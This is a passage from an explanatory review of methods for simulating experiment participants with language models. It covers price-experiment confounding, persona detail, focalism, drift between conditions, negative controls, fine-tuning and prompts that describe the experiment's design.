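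The two tests agree if *Q* includes every question that anyone might express with the same words. One researcher may want the effect of a price change, while a shop's forecasting team may send the same sentence to predict what happens on an ordinary Tuesday. On this view, the ambiguity comes from how a whole community uses a prompt, so a convention could remove it. Researchers and developers could agree that an unexplained price in a simulated experiment is always randomised. Gui and Toubia call for a consensus on prompting among researchers.

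The definition also requires the two correct answers to differ, which depends on the world as well as the wording. If shops set their prices at random, P(*Y* | *D*) and P(*Y* | do(*D*)) would be equal and the shopping prompt would not be ambiguous. The problem should therefore be small for treatments that reveal little about the person or the setting, which probably include the order in which a survey lists its answers. Prices are difficult because they depend on so many other things.

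Even under the interventional reading, a prompt that says only that someone set the price may be ambiguous, because it doesn't say how long the new price will last. A shop can raise a price for an afternoon or permanently, and rivals are much more likely to respond to a permanent rise.

### Would a better model or more training help?

A more capable model could make the bias worse. Lin and colleagues describe language models as reasoning *abductively*, which means inferring the circumstances that best explain the given facts. A weak model might treat $8 for a carton of juice as just a number, while a stronger one might infer an expensive city, a well-off customer and a shop where everything costs more. This skill is useful in most conversations, because people leave out a great deal. In a simulated experiment, however, it means the treatment can change more of what the model assumes about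 the person and the setting.

The evidence on this is mixed. Lin and colleagues checked whether the simulated person's background differed between conditions, which they call *user drift*. In a film-recommendation test, they found very little drift in GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, the two smallest and oldest models, but in an opinion survey Gemma-3-4B drifted more than any other model. A capable model might also infer that it is in an experiment, since few real shoppers have to choose between the words "purchase" and "not purchase". If GPT-5 made that inference in Kong and colleagues' test, it still did not produce a human demand pattern.

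Another possibility is *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, in this case people's answers from a real price experiment. Fine-tuning made the predictions in Gui and Toubia's study much more accurate, but the theorem still applies to a fine-tuned model.

Their example is a firm that randomises the price of Coca-Cola while keeping Pepsi's fixed, then fine-tunes a model on the resulting purchases. Because the prices were random, the slope of purchases against price in these data is the true effect of price. If the firm asks only about Coca-Cola under the same conditions, the model can answer correctly by repeating this pattern, even if nothing in it represents the difference between causation and correlation.

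If the training prompts never mention that the prices were random, the model has no basis for treating the slope as causal. It may treat the slope as an ordinary market correlation, partly due to other factors, and give a biased answer in a new setting. It may also make the opposite error and treat prices as independent of everything else in a setting where they are not.

Gui and Toubia list five forecasts that a firm with only two products might want: what happens if it leaves both prices as usual, changes only the first, changes only the second, changes both, or introduces a third product. A model built to make all five forecasts would probably learn from both ordinary sales records and experiments. If the prompts for both kinds of data use the same sentence about the price, the training examples don't show which purchases came from an experiment.

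## Does describing the shopper in more detail remove the bias?

In the invented market of wealthy and ordinary areas, an economist with the shops' records could recover the true effect of price. They would compare purchases at $4 and $6 within each kind of area, then average the two differences. This is called *controlling for covariates*. Covariates are the other recorded variables, in this case the kind of area. The method works if nothing else that affects purchases varies with the price among shoppers with the same covariates.

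Nobody can fully check that condition, so researchers with human data often control for every pre-treatment variable they have. Doing so cannot change the shoppers' choices, because they made them before the analysis. In a simulation, the variable goes into the prompt, where it can affect the choice. Telling the model that the shopper lives in a wealthy area should stop it from guessing the area from the price, but it also gives the model a new reason to buy or not to buy. Gui and Toubia tested this remedy in three ways.

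### Five hundred personas and one rival price

Gui and Toubia first tested personas that GPT-4o mini wrote itself. For each of the 40 products, the model filled in eleven blanks about a customer, including age, income, occupation, state and home ownership. The price was blank too, so the experiment's prices could not influence who the customer was. They did this 500 times per product, then presented every persona with all 11 prices, so a given shopper had the same income at $1 as at $10.

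With more detailed personas, the average demand curve improved, but the bias remained. The confounding account predicts this, since the prompts still left out the rival's price, the last price paid and the expiry date. Some of the improvement may have come from the temperature, which also changed, from 1 for the original prompts to 0 for these purchase decisions.

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that as a model writes more of a persona's detail, the personas become more positive and subjective, and the simulated results become more biased. Filling in eleven demographic blanks leaves little room for positive language, but the model is still guessing the ages and incomes of a product's buyers, and the real customers may be different.

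In the second test, the prompt also said that a similar product from another brand cost $8.26, the normal price of a 12-pack of Coca-Cola. The demand curve became a step, with every simulated customer buying Coca-Cola at prices up to $8.26 and none buying it at the next price tested, about $9.91. A manager who relied on this curve would expect that increase to lose every customer, but real customers often don't notice what the other brand costs, and some prefer Coke.

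Gui and Toubia attribute the step to *focalism*, which means giving a factor more weight because it has been mentioned. Market researchers know the problem from surveys that ask people to choose between lists of product features. A minor feature gets more attention on a short list than it would in a shop, so the survey overstates its importance. Focalism reduces *ecological validity*, which is how closely the simulated decision resembles the real one. Stating the rival's price therefore removes a source of confounding but makes the decision less realistic.

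Temperature zero probably exaggerates the step. Suppose every persona's probability of buying falls from 55% at $8.26 to 45% at $9.91. At temperature 1, the share of buyers would fall by ten percentage points, but at zero it would fall from 100% to 0% because the model always gives the more likely answer. Rerunning the test at temperature 1 would show how much of the step is due to this setting. A stated rival price doesn't always ruin a simulation. Brand and colleagues included one in their toothpaste prompts and still got a sensible demand curve.

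Gui and Toubia consider giving different personas different prices for competing products, which would smooth the demand curve. But if a firm wants to study one shop on one day, when every customer sees the same prices, varying them across personas would simulate the wrong situation.

### When the control changes the effect

Gui and Toubia add focalism to their equation for demand, *Y* = β*D* + *U*, by letting β depend on how the shopper decides. Call the realistic decision process *M* and its price effect β(*M*). Adding covariates to the prompt may stop *U* from varying with the price, but it may also replace *M* with another process, *M*′. The simulation's error then has two parts:

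error = [β(*M*′) − β(*M*)] + remaining confounding.

In the earlier invented example, stating the rival's price would remove the 12-point bias that turned a true slope of −20 points per dollar into −8. Suppose it also made every shopper compare the two prices, and the slope became −35 points per dollar. The simulated elasticity at $5 would then be −3.5, which is free of confounding but further from the true value of −2.0 than the original estimate of −0.8.

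A researcher who sees only the estimates cannot tell which part of the error has changed. Horton and colleagues simulated an employer choosing between two applicants for a dishwashing job, with and without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. When they added a reference wage of $12 to the prompt, the minimum wage had a larger effect on both the pay and the experience of the person hired. The model may have been inferring a reference wage from what the applicants asked for, and stopped when the prompt gave one. But mentioning $12 could also have made the model give more weight to pay.

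*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The treatment was a trait of the persona, such as a taste for risk, and it affected unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. Stating a strong colour preference almost stopped this, with noticeable shifts in at most 3.6% of 477 test scenarios. However, stating a preference sometimes weakened the effect the researchers wanted to measure. In one model, Qwen3-32B, preferences of one kind (for muted colours, say) cut the treatment's effect on the decisions it was supposed to influence to 82% of its original size. This is the change from *M* to *M*′ in a setting where the researchers could measure it.

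Describing the shopper in more detail mostly failed to remove the bias when the shopper had no strong preference, which is true of many people. When the prompt described the person as having no preference, the models' answers still shifted in 38–76% of scenarios, depending on the model. Detailed life stories did little better. In a simulated investment choice, the prompts described the person as neutral about colour and the brochure colours as random. The estimated effect of risk appetite was still 95 percentage points when the riskier fund had the vivid brochure, and 69.5 when it had the muted one. Some models whose answers shifted had correctly reported, when asked, that the person was neutral.

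In the Coca-Cola test, an obvious way to avoid the step is to give the rival's price and add that the shopper ignores it. Ren and colleagues tested tastes rather than prices, but their results suggest that such a sentence might not work.

### Adding traits in twelve stages

For their third test, Gui and Toubia used real people from the *Twin-2K-500* panel, who had answered the same 40 purchase questions and many others. The first personas contained 14 demographic variables. Eleven more stages added psychological and economic measures, nearly always one at a time. At each stage, they compared the simulated and human purchase probabilities for every combination of product and price. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between the two probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1.

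| Stage | Added to the persona | Variables in total | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demographics | 14 | 0.225 |
| 2 | Tightwad-spendthrift score | 15 | 0.097 |
| 3 | Discount rate and present bias (two measures of impatience) | 17 | 0.099 |
| 4 | Risk aversion | 18 | 0.141 |
| 5 | Loss aversion | 19 | 0.148 |
| 6 | Financial literacy | 20 | 0.152 |
| 7 | Numeracy | 21 | 0.171 |
| 8 | Mental accounting | 22 | 0.165 |
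| 9 | Maximisation (seeking the best option) | 23 | 0.170 |
| 10 | Minimalism | 24 | 0.184 |
| 11 | Environmental attitudes | 25 | 0.203 |
| 12 | Big Five personality traits | 30 | 0.193 |

Adding the tightwad-spendthrift score, which runs from people who find it hard to spend money to people who find it hard to stop, cut the error by more than half. Eight of the ten variables added later increased the error. But the full set of 30 variables still gave a smaller error than demographics alone, so these results don't justify going back to the simplest persona.

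Gui and Toubia suggest that focalism may explain the rise, since each new trait gets more weight than it would have in a real purchase. There is independent evidence that models overweight the traits in a persona. *Answering the persona, not the person* compared 14,000 European survey respondents with simulated subjects built from their attributes. On a common scale, the persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the human ones, and the attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate. Bang and colleagues found that a stated political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in people's answers.

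If the attribute most closely related to the question has the most influence on the model's answer, the tightwad score is the obvious candidate when the question is about buying something. The model may have overweighted that score too, but with the effect of reducing the error. Focalism would then partly explain both the best result in the table and the worse ones that follow.

Gui and Toubia report only one order of adding traits, so their test can't separate the effect of each trait from the effect of its position. The largest increase, 0.042, came with risk aversion. Risk aversion might cause an increase wherever it is added, or only in combination with the impatience measures before it. Adding each trait separately to the demographics, or averaging over many random orders, would help distinguish these possibilities.

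Longer prompts are a less likely cause. The prompts for the full digital twins built from the same panel contained about 128,000 characters of survey answers, yet the twins' average demand curve sloped down at every positive price. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) compared the numbers that models compute internally when they answer as different personas. The numbers for different personas became more alike as the researchers added attributes, but changed little when only the prompt's length changed, which suggests that the attributes interfere with one another.

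The model may also misinterpret the scores. The prompts gave most of them as a number and a percentile, with a short note. The note for risk aversion said that a higher score meant a greater tendency towards risk aversion in choices between a certain sum and a lottery. It is hard to say how this should affect a decision to buy a carton of juice. If the model interpreted the score as general caution, it could make the simulated shopper reluctant to buy anything. That would be a wrong inference rather than too much weight on a correct one. Adding a meaningless score to the prompt would be a useful control. If it raised the error as much as the risk aversion score did, adding any extra score would be enough to explain the increase.

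MAE is an imperfect measure here because it combines errors in the overall level of purchases with errors in the response to price. Suppose human purchases fall steadily from 70% to 30% over the 11 prices. A simulation that falls from 90% to 50% has the right slope but an MAE of 0.20. One that stays at 50% doesn't respond to price, yet its MAE is only about 0.11. The tightwad score may have worked mainly by correcting the overall level of spending, in which case the drop to 0.097 is weak evidence about confounding. The slope at each stage would be more informative.

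### Do richer personas help in other studies?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting answers, partly because they measure different things. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies on members of the *Twin-2K-500* panel and their digital twins. Twins with more than 500 survey answers in the prompt had an average accuracy of 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.746 for twins with only 14 demographic variables and 0.734 for twins with no personal information. The extra answers did help the model tell people apart, raising the correlation between human and simulated responses from 0.145 to 0.197, which is still low.

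Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, found a clearer benefit. They compared personas based on seven demographic variables with personas based on a person's full survey answers, about 175 for each European respondent. The demographic personas clustered around average opinions and showed too much financial knowledge. When the researchers reran an American study of retirement saving, only the survey-based personas reproduced how risk tolerance, financial knowledge and attention to the future interact, though some effects still had the wrong size or direction.

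In other studies, simpler prompts did as well as detailed ones or better. In a marketing task, Bhattacharyya and colleagues got 61.8% accuracy from personas that stated only age and gender, compared with 52.7% from detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50.7% from profiles written by experts. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found that adding eight demographic attributes to a prompt with no persona brought no clear gain, and in many cases made the answers match the human survey less closely. It tested two small models, so this may not hold for current large ones.

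None of these comparisons directly tests whether added detail removes bias from a price effect. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) explains that a richer history can improve predictions for individuals on average without improving the estimate of a difference between groups, and a price effect is such a difference. *Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) did study prices. It asked 522 Koreans what they would pay for a concert and an exhibition. Turning the 65 facts in each persona into a life story gave no significant gain over listing them.

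The relevance of the details seems to matter more than their number. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) matched simulated players to people in economic games. With two to five traits per persona, economic traits fitted better than the Big Five or traits with no plausible connection to the games. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, gave personas instructions based on economic theory and predicted play in new games better than with an unmodified model. Giving the personas hobbies or favourite television shows did little to improve the predictions.

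In a price experiment, the prompt needs to specify the facts that affect the purchase and that the model would otherwise assume differently at different prices. These may not include demographics. When Lin and colleagues added region, income, education and marital status to personas in an opinion survey, several models at first drifted more between conditions. The drift fell only after the researchers added religion and then questions chosen for that experiment.

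## How can a researcher detect that the simulated people differ between conditions?

Adding facts to a persona can make the simulated people more alike or less alike across conditions, and a researcher can't tell which from the main result alone. Lin and colleagues proposed a test for user drift between conditions and a procedure for reducing it.

They give the example of two AI health coaches. To find out which one people would prefer, a researcher has a language model play a 30-year-old man in a conversation with each. One coach discusses his exercise habits and physical condition in technical terms, and the other speaks in general terms. To keep each conversation coherent, the model may play a serious athlete with the first coach and a much less active man with the second. If the second coach gets a higher satisfaction rating, it may be because it is the better coach or because the less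 active man was easier to please.

A real man's fitness would be fixed before he met either coach, but the model infers the simulated man's fitness partly from what the coach says. In the earlier notation, the simulation averages over P(*X* | *A*, *L*) instead of P(*X* | *L*), where *A* is the treatment and *L* is the stated traits.

One of Lin and colleagues' experiments shows how this distorts an estimate. They asked simulated Americans whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority for the federal government. The question followed one of two leading statements, one citing national security and the strain on public resources, the other citing immigrants' contribution to the economy. The numbers in this table are invented.

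| | After the security statement | After the economy statement |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans who answer "high priority" | 90% | 80% |
| Others who answer "high priority" | 40% | 30% |
| Share of runs in which the model plays a Republican | 60% | 45% |
| Overall share of "high priority" answers | 70% | 52.5% |

Compared with the economy statement, the security statement adds 10 percentage points among Republicans and 10 among everyone else, so the true effect is 10 points. The simulation shows 17.5, because the security statement also made the model play Republicans more often. Lin and colleagues call the extra 7.5 points *selection bias* and show that

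true effect = observed effect − average selection bias.

Selection bias is the difference between the answers that the two groups would give to the same statement. If the group that is 45% Republican had read the security statement, 62.5% of that group would have answered "high priority", compared with 70% of the group that is 60% Republican. This gap is 7.5 points, and it is the same for the economy statement, so the average selection bias is also 7.5 points.

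Drift can also hide an effect. If the model had played Republicans in 45% of runs after the security statement and 60% after the economy statement, the observed effect would have been only 2.5 points.

Nobody can do this calculation for a real simulation, because it requires knowing every trait that affects the answer. But a researcher can look for signs that the traits have changed.

### Questions the treatment should not affect

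Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they compare treated and untreated people, and one of their tools is the *negative control outcome*. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) defines it as a variable that the treatment does not causally affect. If that variable differs between the groups, something other than the treatment must explain the difference.

*Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* describes research by Bots and colleagues on COVID-19 vaccines and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Infections and lockdowns could have affected myocarditis rates around the time of vaccination, so the researchers also looked at swimmer's ear. No evidence links this ear infection to the vaccine, but infections and lockdowns might affect it in the same way as myocarditis. If swimmer's ear had also become more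 common after vaccination, the researchers would have had reason to doubt that the vaccine caused a rise in myocarditis.

The researcher can ask the simulated subject about a trait that the prompt doesn't state. Lin and colleagues look for a question whose answer depends on the unstated traits that might drift between conditions. The treatment must also have no effect on that answer in a real experiment.

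In the health coach example, the number of marathons the man ran before the conversation would be a good choice, since neither coach can change it and it separates athletes from other people. The coaches can't change his citizenship either, but it is only weakly related to his fitness. His satisfaction with his fitness is more closely related, but a good coach might change it.

The past price in Gui and Toubia's grocery prompts serves as a negative control outcome, though they don't call it that. They also report that the customer's demographic characteristics changed with the price, so both the simulated person and the setting differed between conditions. Lin and colleagues' questions are mostly about the person, so a price experiment would also need questions about the shop.

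A researcher can easily ask simulated people many questions about their traits, but with enough questions, some answers will differ between conditions by chance. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guide for epidemiologists, recommends setting out the expected sources and direction of bias in advance. In a grocery experiment, the researcher might predict that a high juice price makes the model assume a wealthy neighbourhood, then ask what homes there cost. If the answers rose with the price of juice, this would be much better evidence that the simulated people differ than an unexpected difference in one of 50 traits.

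### How large is the difference?

Lin and colleagues measure drift with the *total variation distance* (TVD) between the answers in the two conditions. For each possible answer, they take the difference between its shares in the two conditions and ignore the sign. They then add up the differences and halve the total:

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(*Z* | *A* = 1, *L*) − P(*Z* | *A* = 0, *L*)|,

where *Z* is the negative control outcome and the sum runs over its possible values. In the invented example, the shares of Republicans and others are 60% and 40% in one condition and 45% and 55% in the other. The TVD is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, which means that 15% of the answers in one condition would have to change to match the other. A TVD of 0 means that the shares are identical, and 1 means that the two conditions have no answers in common.

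Even without drift, the TVD calculated from a finite sample is almost never zero. Two batches of answers from the same simulated person differ by chance, and TVD is positive whichever direction they differ in. If a model's true probabilities for a two-option question are 50/50 in both conditions, the expected TVD is about 0.10 with 30 answers per condition and about 0.25 with five. Averaging over many personas gives a more precise estimate of this chance-level TVD but does not lower it.

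A researcher can measure the floor by running the same persona twice under the same treatment and calculating the TVD between the two batches. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, consider this comparison necessary before interpreting any difference between conditions. If the floor is 0.10, an observed TVD of 0.15 is much weaker evidence of drift than it would be if the floor were near zero.

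The floor can also change during a study. A more detailed persona may make the model's answers less varied. If the probabilities of two answers go from 50/50 to 95/5 in both conditions, the floor for 30 answers per condition falls from about 0.10 to about 0.04, even though there was no drift before or after the change. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that sampling keeps TVD above zero, but their procedure has no same-condition comparison, so a falling floor could account for part of the decline in drift they report.

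TVD also doesn't show how large the bias is. In the invented example, Republicans were 50 points more likely than others to answer "high priority", and a TVD of 0.15 produced a bias of 7.5 points. If the gap had been 10 points, the same TVD would have produced a bias of only 1.5 points. Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn that a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main result. They also note that opposing biases can cancel out in the control, so finding no difference there doesn't prove that the groups are alike.

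### What six models did with an age and a sex

Lin and colleagues ran three experiments, each starting with personas defined only by age and sex. In the immigration survey, the negative controls were citizenship, race, party, ideology and answers to five other questions about federal priorities, including climate change and gun violence.

In the other two experiments, the simulated subject asked an AI recommender for a book or a film. The recommender had instructions to discuss one title either positively or negatively. After several turns of conversation, the subject rated how likely it was to read or watch the title on a four-point scale. The negative controls were the same four personal traits, plus whether the subject had already heard of the title.

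Lin and colleagues asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that an answer about party could not influence the main answer. For five of the models, they used 100 personas and 30 trials per persona in each condition, or 6,000 simulated interactions in every round of an experiment. Gemini 3 Flash was too expensive to run at that scale, so they used 10 personas and five trials.

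Lin and colleagues found substantial differences between conditions across models and datasets. In the survey, most models apart from Gemma-3-4B drifted by similar amounts, but the amounts varied more in the recommendation experiments. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B drifted little in the film experiment, and Lin and colleagues suggest this is because these models are worse at inferring a person from context.

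Refusals may be a simpler explanation for GPT-OSS-20B, which often declined to answer the demographic questions in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues recorded these refusals as "Unknown". If 80% of answers are "Unknown" in both conditions, the TVD cannot exceed 0.20, even if the remaining answers don't overlap at all between conditions. A shift from 60/40 to 45/55 among those remaining answers would add only 0.03 to the TVD. The model might therefore have drifted considerably without the test detecting it.

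Some of the survey questions may have the opposite fault. The security statement mentions national security, and one negative control asks how much priority the government should give to terrorism. A real respondent might well rate terrorism higher after reading that statement. Part of the difference would then be a genuine effect of the treatment, which the test would wrongly count as drift. Race and citizenship don't have this problem. Lin and colleagues see a similar trade-off in the book experiment, where the demographic controls hardly changed in some models and the more targeted control may have responded to the treatment.

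### Adding facts until the groups match

To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues let the model fill in some of the unstated variables, then fix the answers for both conditions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run both conditions with the current personas, and record the main outcome and the negative controls.
2. Calculate the TVD for each persona and average the results. Stop if the average is at or below a threshold chosen in advance.
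3. Otherwise, ask the simulated subjects in both conditions for new facts, such as region and income.
4. For each persona, pick one set of answers at random from all the trials in both conditions, and add it to the persona.
5. Start again from the first step, without the earlier conversations.

With 30 trials per condition, the researcher has 60 sets of answers to choose from for each persona in the fourth step. The sets come from both conditions because a persona built only from answers given after the security statement would resemble the people the model assumes after that statement. Choosing at random is meant to preserve the variety of the simulated population.

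Lin and colleagues added facts two at a time, starting with region and income, then education and marital status, then religion and religious attendance. They followed these with 20 questions that a language model had written specifically for the experiment, such as whether the person worked in an industry that often employs immigrants. They kept the batches small because long prompts cost more and can make a model perform worse, and because every added fact may narrow the population. Even so, the reported runs took about 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors.

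In the survey, drift fell and then levelled off, after the early rise in some models. The recommendation experiments gave less consistent results. Drift clearly fell in Gemma-4-31B for both books and films, in Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-3-4B for books, and in both versions of Qwen3-30B for films. It barely changed in GPT-OSS-20B.

Added facts can only help if the model keeps using them. After the conversations about books, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated subjects to repeat the facts in their personas. Gemma-4-31B recalled the most, and the adjustment also worked best for it in the recommendation experiments. But recall can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-4B recalled by far the least, and the adjustment still worked better for it in the book experiment than for the much larger Qwen3 models.

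The estimated treatment effects changed in the early rounds and then settled. Lin and colleagues argue that extra facts should hardly affect the estimate if the two groups are already alike, so they take the early changes as evidence that drift had biased the original estimates. This is plausible, but Gui and Toubia's work on focalism suggests another explanation. An added fact can change how the simulated subject decides, which would change the estimate even without drift.

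An estimate may also be stable for the wrong reason. In the survey, Gemini 3 Flash's estimated effect started close to zero and settled at zero. Lin and colleagues think this is most likely because Google trained the model to stay neutral on sensitive topics. Such a model might give the same answer after either statement, and the researcher would then learn nothing about how people respond to them.

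### When the reported traits match but the choices do not

The test relies on asking simulated subjects about themselves, but a model can describe a person correctly while its choices for that person shift. Ren and colleagues found this in 515 of 800 combinations of model and question. In these, the model reported with at least 90% accuracy that the person had no preference, for instance about colours, yet changing an unrelated trait, such as the person's taste for risk, shifted its choices by a total variation distance of more than 0.15. Ren and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly, so sampling noise did not inflate these figures.

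Ren and colleagues traced most of the shift to the moment when the model compares the options. A language model draws on earlier parts of the prompt through a mechanism called *attention*. When the researchers blocked attention to the description of the person's taste for risk (or whichever trait was varied) during the comparison, the unwanted shift fell by 72–88% in the five models tested. Reports of neutrality remained at least 97.7% accurate.

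A trait question in a separate copy of the conversation might miss this kind of drift. The parallel with Lin and colleagues' test is incomplete, because Ren and colleagues' prompts stated the preference and the model only had to repeat it. Still, including some choices among the negative controls would be sensible. In a grocery experiment, the simulated shopper could also choose between two free carrier bags of different colours, a choice that the price of juice should not affect.

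### Alike in both conditions, but unlike real people

The adjustment may also remove part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. The simulated subjects answer the new questions after reading the leading statement, and some of those questions, such as how immigration affects the local economy, are very close to the main one. A statement about immigrants' economic contribution might persuade a real person partly by changing their view on this question. Once the persona fixes that view, the statement can no longer change it, and the estimated effect may be too small. Asking about settled facts, such as whether the person has ever lived abroad, avoids the problem.

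The two groups can also become more alike while both move away from the population the researcher started with. Lin and colleagues combined the conditions, compared Gemma-4-31B's survey answers across rounds, and found that the overall distributions of some negative controls had changed. They treat this as a question of external validity, which their method does not address.

Their results are compatible with Gui and Toubia's twelve-stage test, in which some added traits made the simulated purchases less accurate, because TVD compares two simulated groups with each other, whereas the mean absolute error compares simulated purchases with human ones. Suppose 60% of real shoppers would buy a product at $4 and 45% at $6. If every simulated shopper is described as always comparing the price with a $5 rival product's, the simulated shares might be 95% and 5%. The simulated people could be identical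 at both prices, with a TVD of zero apart from sampling noise, but the estimated effect would be 90 percentage points instead of 15.

Lin and colleagues did not compare any of their adjusted effects with an effect measured in people. They took the personas' ages and sexes from a human survey dataset. That dataset also contains people's answers, but the respondents had not read the leading statements, so their answers could not show what effect the statements have.

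Kutzner and colleagues suggest making the missing comparison with human subjects by recruiting people who match the personas and assigning them at random to the same treatments. Researchers would then check whether the average effect agrees with the simulated one, and whether the groups that respond most strongly are the same as in the simulation.

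## Does telling the model how the experiment was designed help?

Gui and Toubia tested a remedy that describes the experiment to the model without adding detail about the shopper. They call this *unblinding*, because it gives the model information that researchers normally keep from their subjects. To see whether it helped, they compared the simulated answers with human ones.

The blinded and unblinded versions differed only in the system prompt. In the blinded version, the model played a customer filling in a blank. In the unblinded version, it played an expert in predicting customer behaviour who had to fill in the customer's answer. The unblinded prompt described a survey about the product in which the price was drawn uniformly at random between a stated minimum and maximum, and the customer saw one price and knew nothing about the draw.

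In the earlier invented market, a $6 price was a sign of a wealthy area. If a random draw sets the price, the model should assume the same mix of areas, rival prices and expiry dates at $6 as at $4. The observational question would need a different prompt, so the impossibility theorem, which covers two questions that share a prompt, does not apply.

Gui and Toubia argue that the prompt should state the range of prices as well as the fact that they were randomised. A range that starts at zero shows that a free product is part of the study. The range also reveals the regular price, which the human respondents never saw. Prices ran from zero to double the regular price, so the regular price is the midpoint. For a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, the range is $0 to $16.52 and the midpoint is $8.26.

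### How far the errors fell

Unblinding lowered the mean absolute error (MAE) for every OpenAI model that Gui and Toubia tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, including models that reason before they answer. The reduction ranged from 1% to over 60%.

These are percentages of each model's own error, so they don't show how accurate the predictions became. For GPT-4o mini, the MAE fell from 0.532 to 0.397. The blinded model's MAE of 0.532 is worse than guessing 0.5 for every product at every price, which could never be off by more than 0.5 because purchase probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

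The second figure is also poor, since the constant guess would have a larger error than 0.397 only if most of the human shares were below about 10% or above about 90%. That is unlikely for ordinary groceries at prices from zero to double the usual. Because the error started so high, its fall could also come mostly from a more accurate overall level of purchases, with little improvement in the slope.

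Fine-tuning on human data helped far more. Gui and Toubia divided the 40 products into drinks, refrigerated goods, snacks and baked goods, and household and pet supplies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on people's answers about three of the groups and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each group in turn. For example, a model tuned on answers about juice, yoghurt and crisps might have to predict purchases of dog food. They tried both prompts for tuning and both for testing.

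| Data and prompt used for fine-tuning | MAE, tested blinded | MAE, tested unblinded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, blinded | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, unblinded | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, blinded | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, unblinded | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Fine-tuning with blinded prompts cut the mean absolute error from 0.532 to 0.134. Using unblinded prompts for both tuning and testing cut it by a further 16%, to 0.113. This second reduction is more impressive than it looks because part of the remaining error is chance. About 90 people saw each product at each price, and each simulated purchase share comes from 50 answers. If the true probability of a purchase were 50% everywhere, a perfect model would still have an error of about 0.07.

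The price range alone could explain the improvement, even if mentioning the randomisation adds nothing. A model that sees paper towels at $8.87 has to know whether that is cheap. If the prompt also gives a range of $0 to $44.36, the model can work out that $8.87 is a fifth of the way up. It can then apply what it has learned from other products about how purchases fall along the range. Testing a prompt that gives the range but doesn't mention a random draw would show how much of the gain comes from each.

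### Adding the wrong data

Gui and Toubia added 10,000 Amazon purchase records to the survey data to imitate a firm that fine-tunes one model on both experiments and sales records. The Amazon records don't include decisions not to buy, so they are a poor guide to how people respond to price.

When the model was tuned and tested with blinded prompts, its error rose from 0.134 to 0.233. With unblinded prompts at both stages, it rose only from 0.113 to 0.120. The argument about ambiguity predicts this difference, because the Amazon examples used the same system prompt as the blinded survey examples, except that the shopper was online instead of in a grocery store.

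Gui and Toubia conclude that describing the design lets the model give more weight to the experimental data. A simpler possibility is that any distinctive label would have the same effect. The model tuned on blinded prompts recovered to 0.126 when they tested it with the unblinded prompt, even though none of its tuning examples mentioned randomisation. Perhaps the new wording was different enough from the Amazon examples to weaken their influence.

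One result in the table counts against this. Gui and Toubia give only one prompt for the Amazon examples, which casts the model as a customer. A model tuned on unblinded survey data would therefore have been trained on the customer prompt only in examples that ended in a purchase. If it had learned only to associate each prompt with the data paired with it, it should have done very badly when tested as a customer, but its error was 0.145. Repeating the exercise with the description replaced by a meaningless label, such as "dataset A", would help settle the matter.

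### From customer to forecaster

The comparison has a more basic weakness. The unblinded prompt describes the design and also changes the model's role from customer to forecaster, so either change could have reduced the error.

It probably matters whether a model is asked to predict an experiment's result or to play its participants. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) built 30 simulated experiments from classic social science studies. In one test, a model directly predicted which way a change in conditions would move the outcome. In the other, it played the participants in each condition, and the researchers calculated the effect from their actions. The best model scored 0.847 for getting the direction right when it predicted and 0.453 when it simulated.

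The gap may be smaller for a lone shopper, because many of the participants in these simulations respond to one another, and Zheng and colleagues found that results were worse when the chain of cause and effect was longer. Still, Gui and Toubia's results might have improved if the prompt had asked the model to predict what a customer would do rather than to act as the customer, even without mentioning an experiment.

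Giving the model the role of a forecaster could also distort the results. An expert who believes that 70% of customers would buy, but who must give a single answer, should choose "purchase" every time because that is more likely. Fifty such forecasts would put the share of buyers at 100%. Asking for a percentage would avoid this.

*LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for purchase probabilities while keeping the model in the role of a customer. GPT-5-mini plays an H&M customer with a given age, shopping frequency and usual spending. It receives a product's description, photograph and a list of prices, and returns the probability of a purchase at each price. In the paper's example, the product is a pair of denim trousers at ten prices from $11.99 to $19.99.

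This prompt gives the price range but doesn't mention randomisation. All the probabilities come from one call, so the implied shopper and shop are less likely to change with the price. The drawback is focalism. A customer in a shop sees one price, but a customer who sees ten side by side will almost certainly notice that the study is about price.

### Describing the design to the participant

Kong and colleagues kept the model in the participant's role and added an introduction to the study. It explains that each participant sees one of 40 products at one of 11 prices, from 0% to 200% of the regular price, and decides whether to buy. It ends by telling the model that the researchers have manipulated the price in its own question, but it never uses the word "random".

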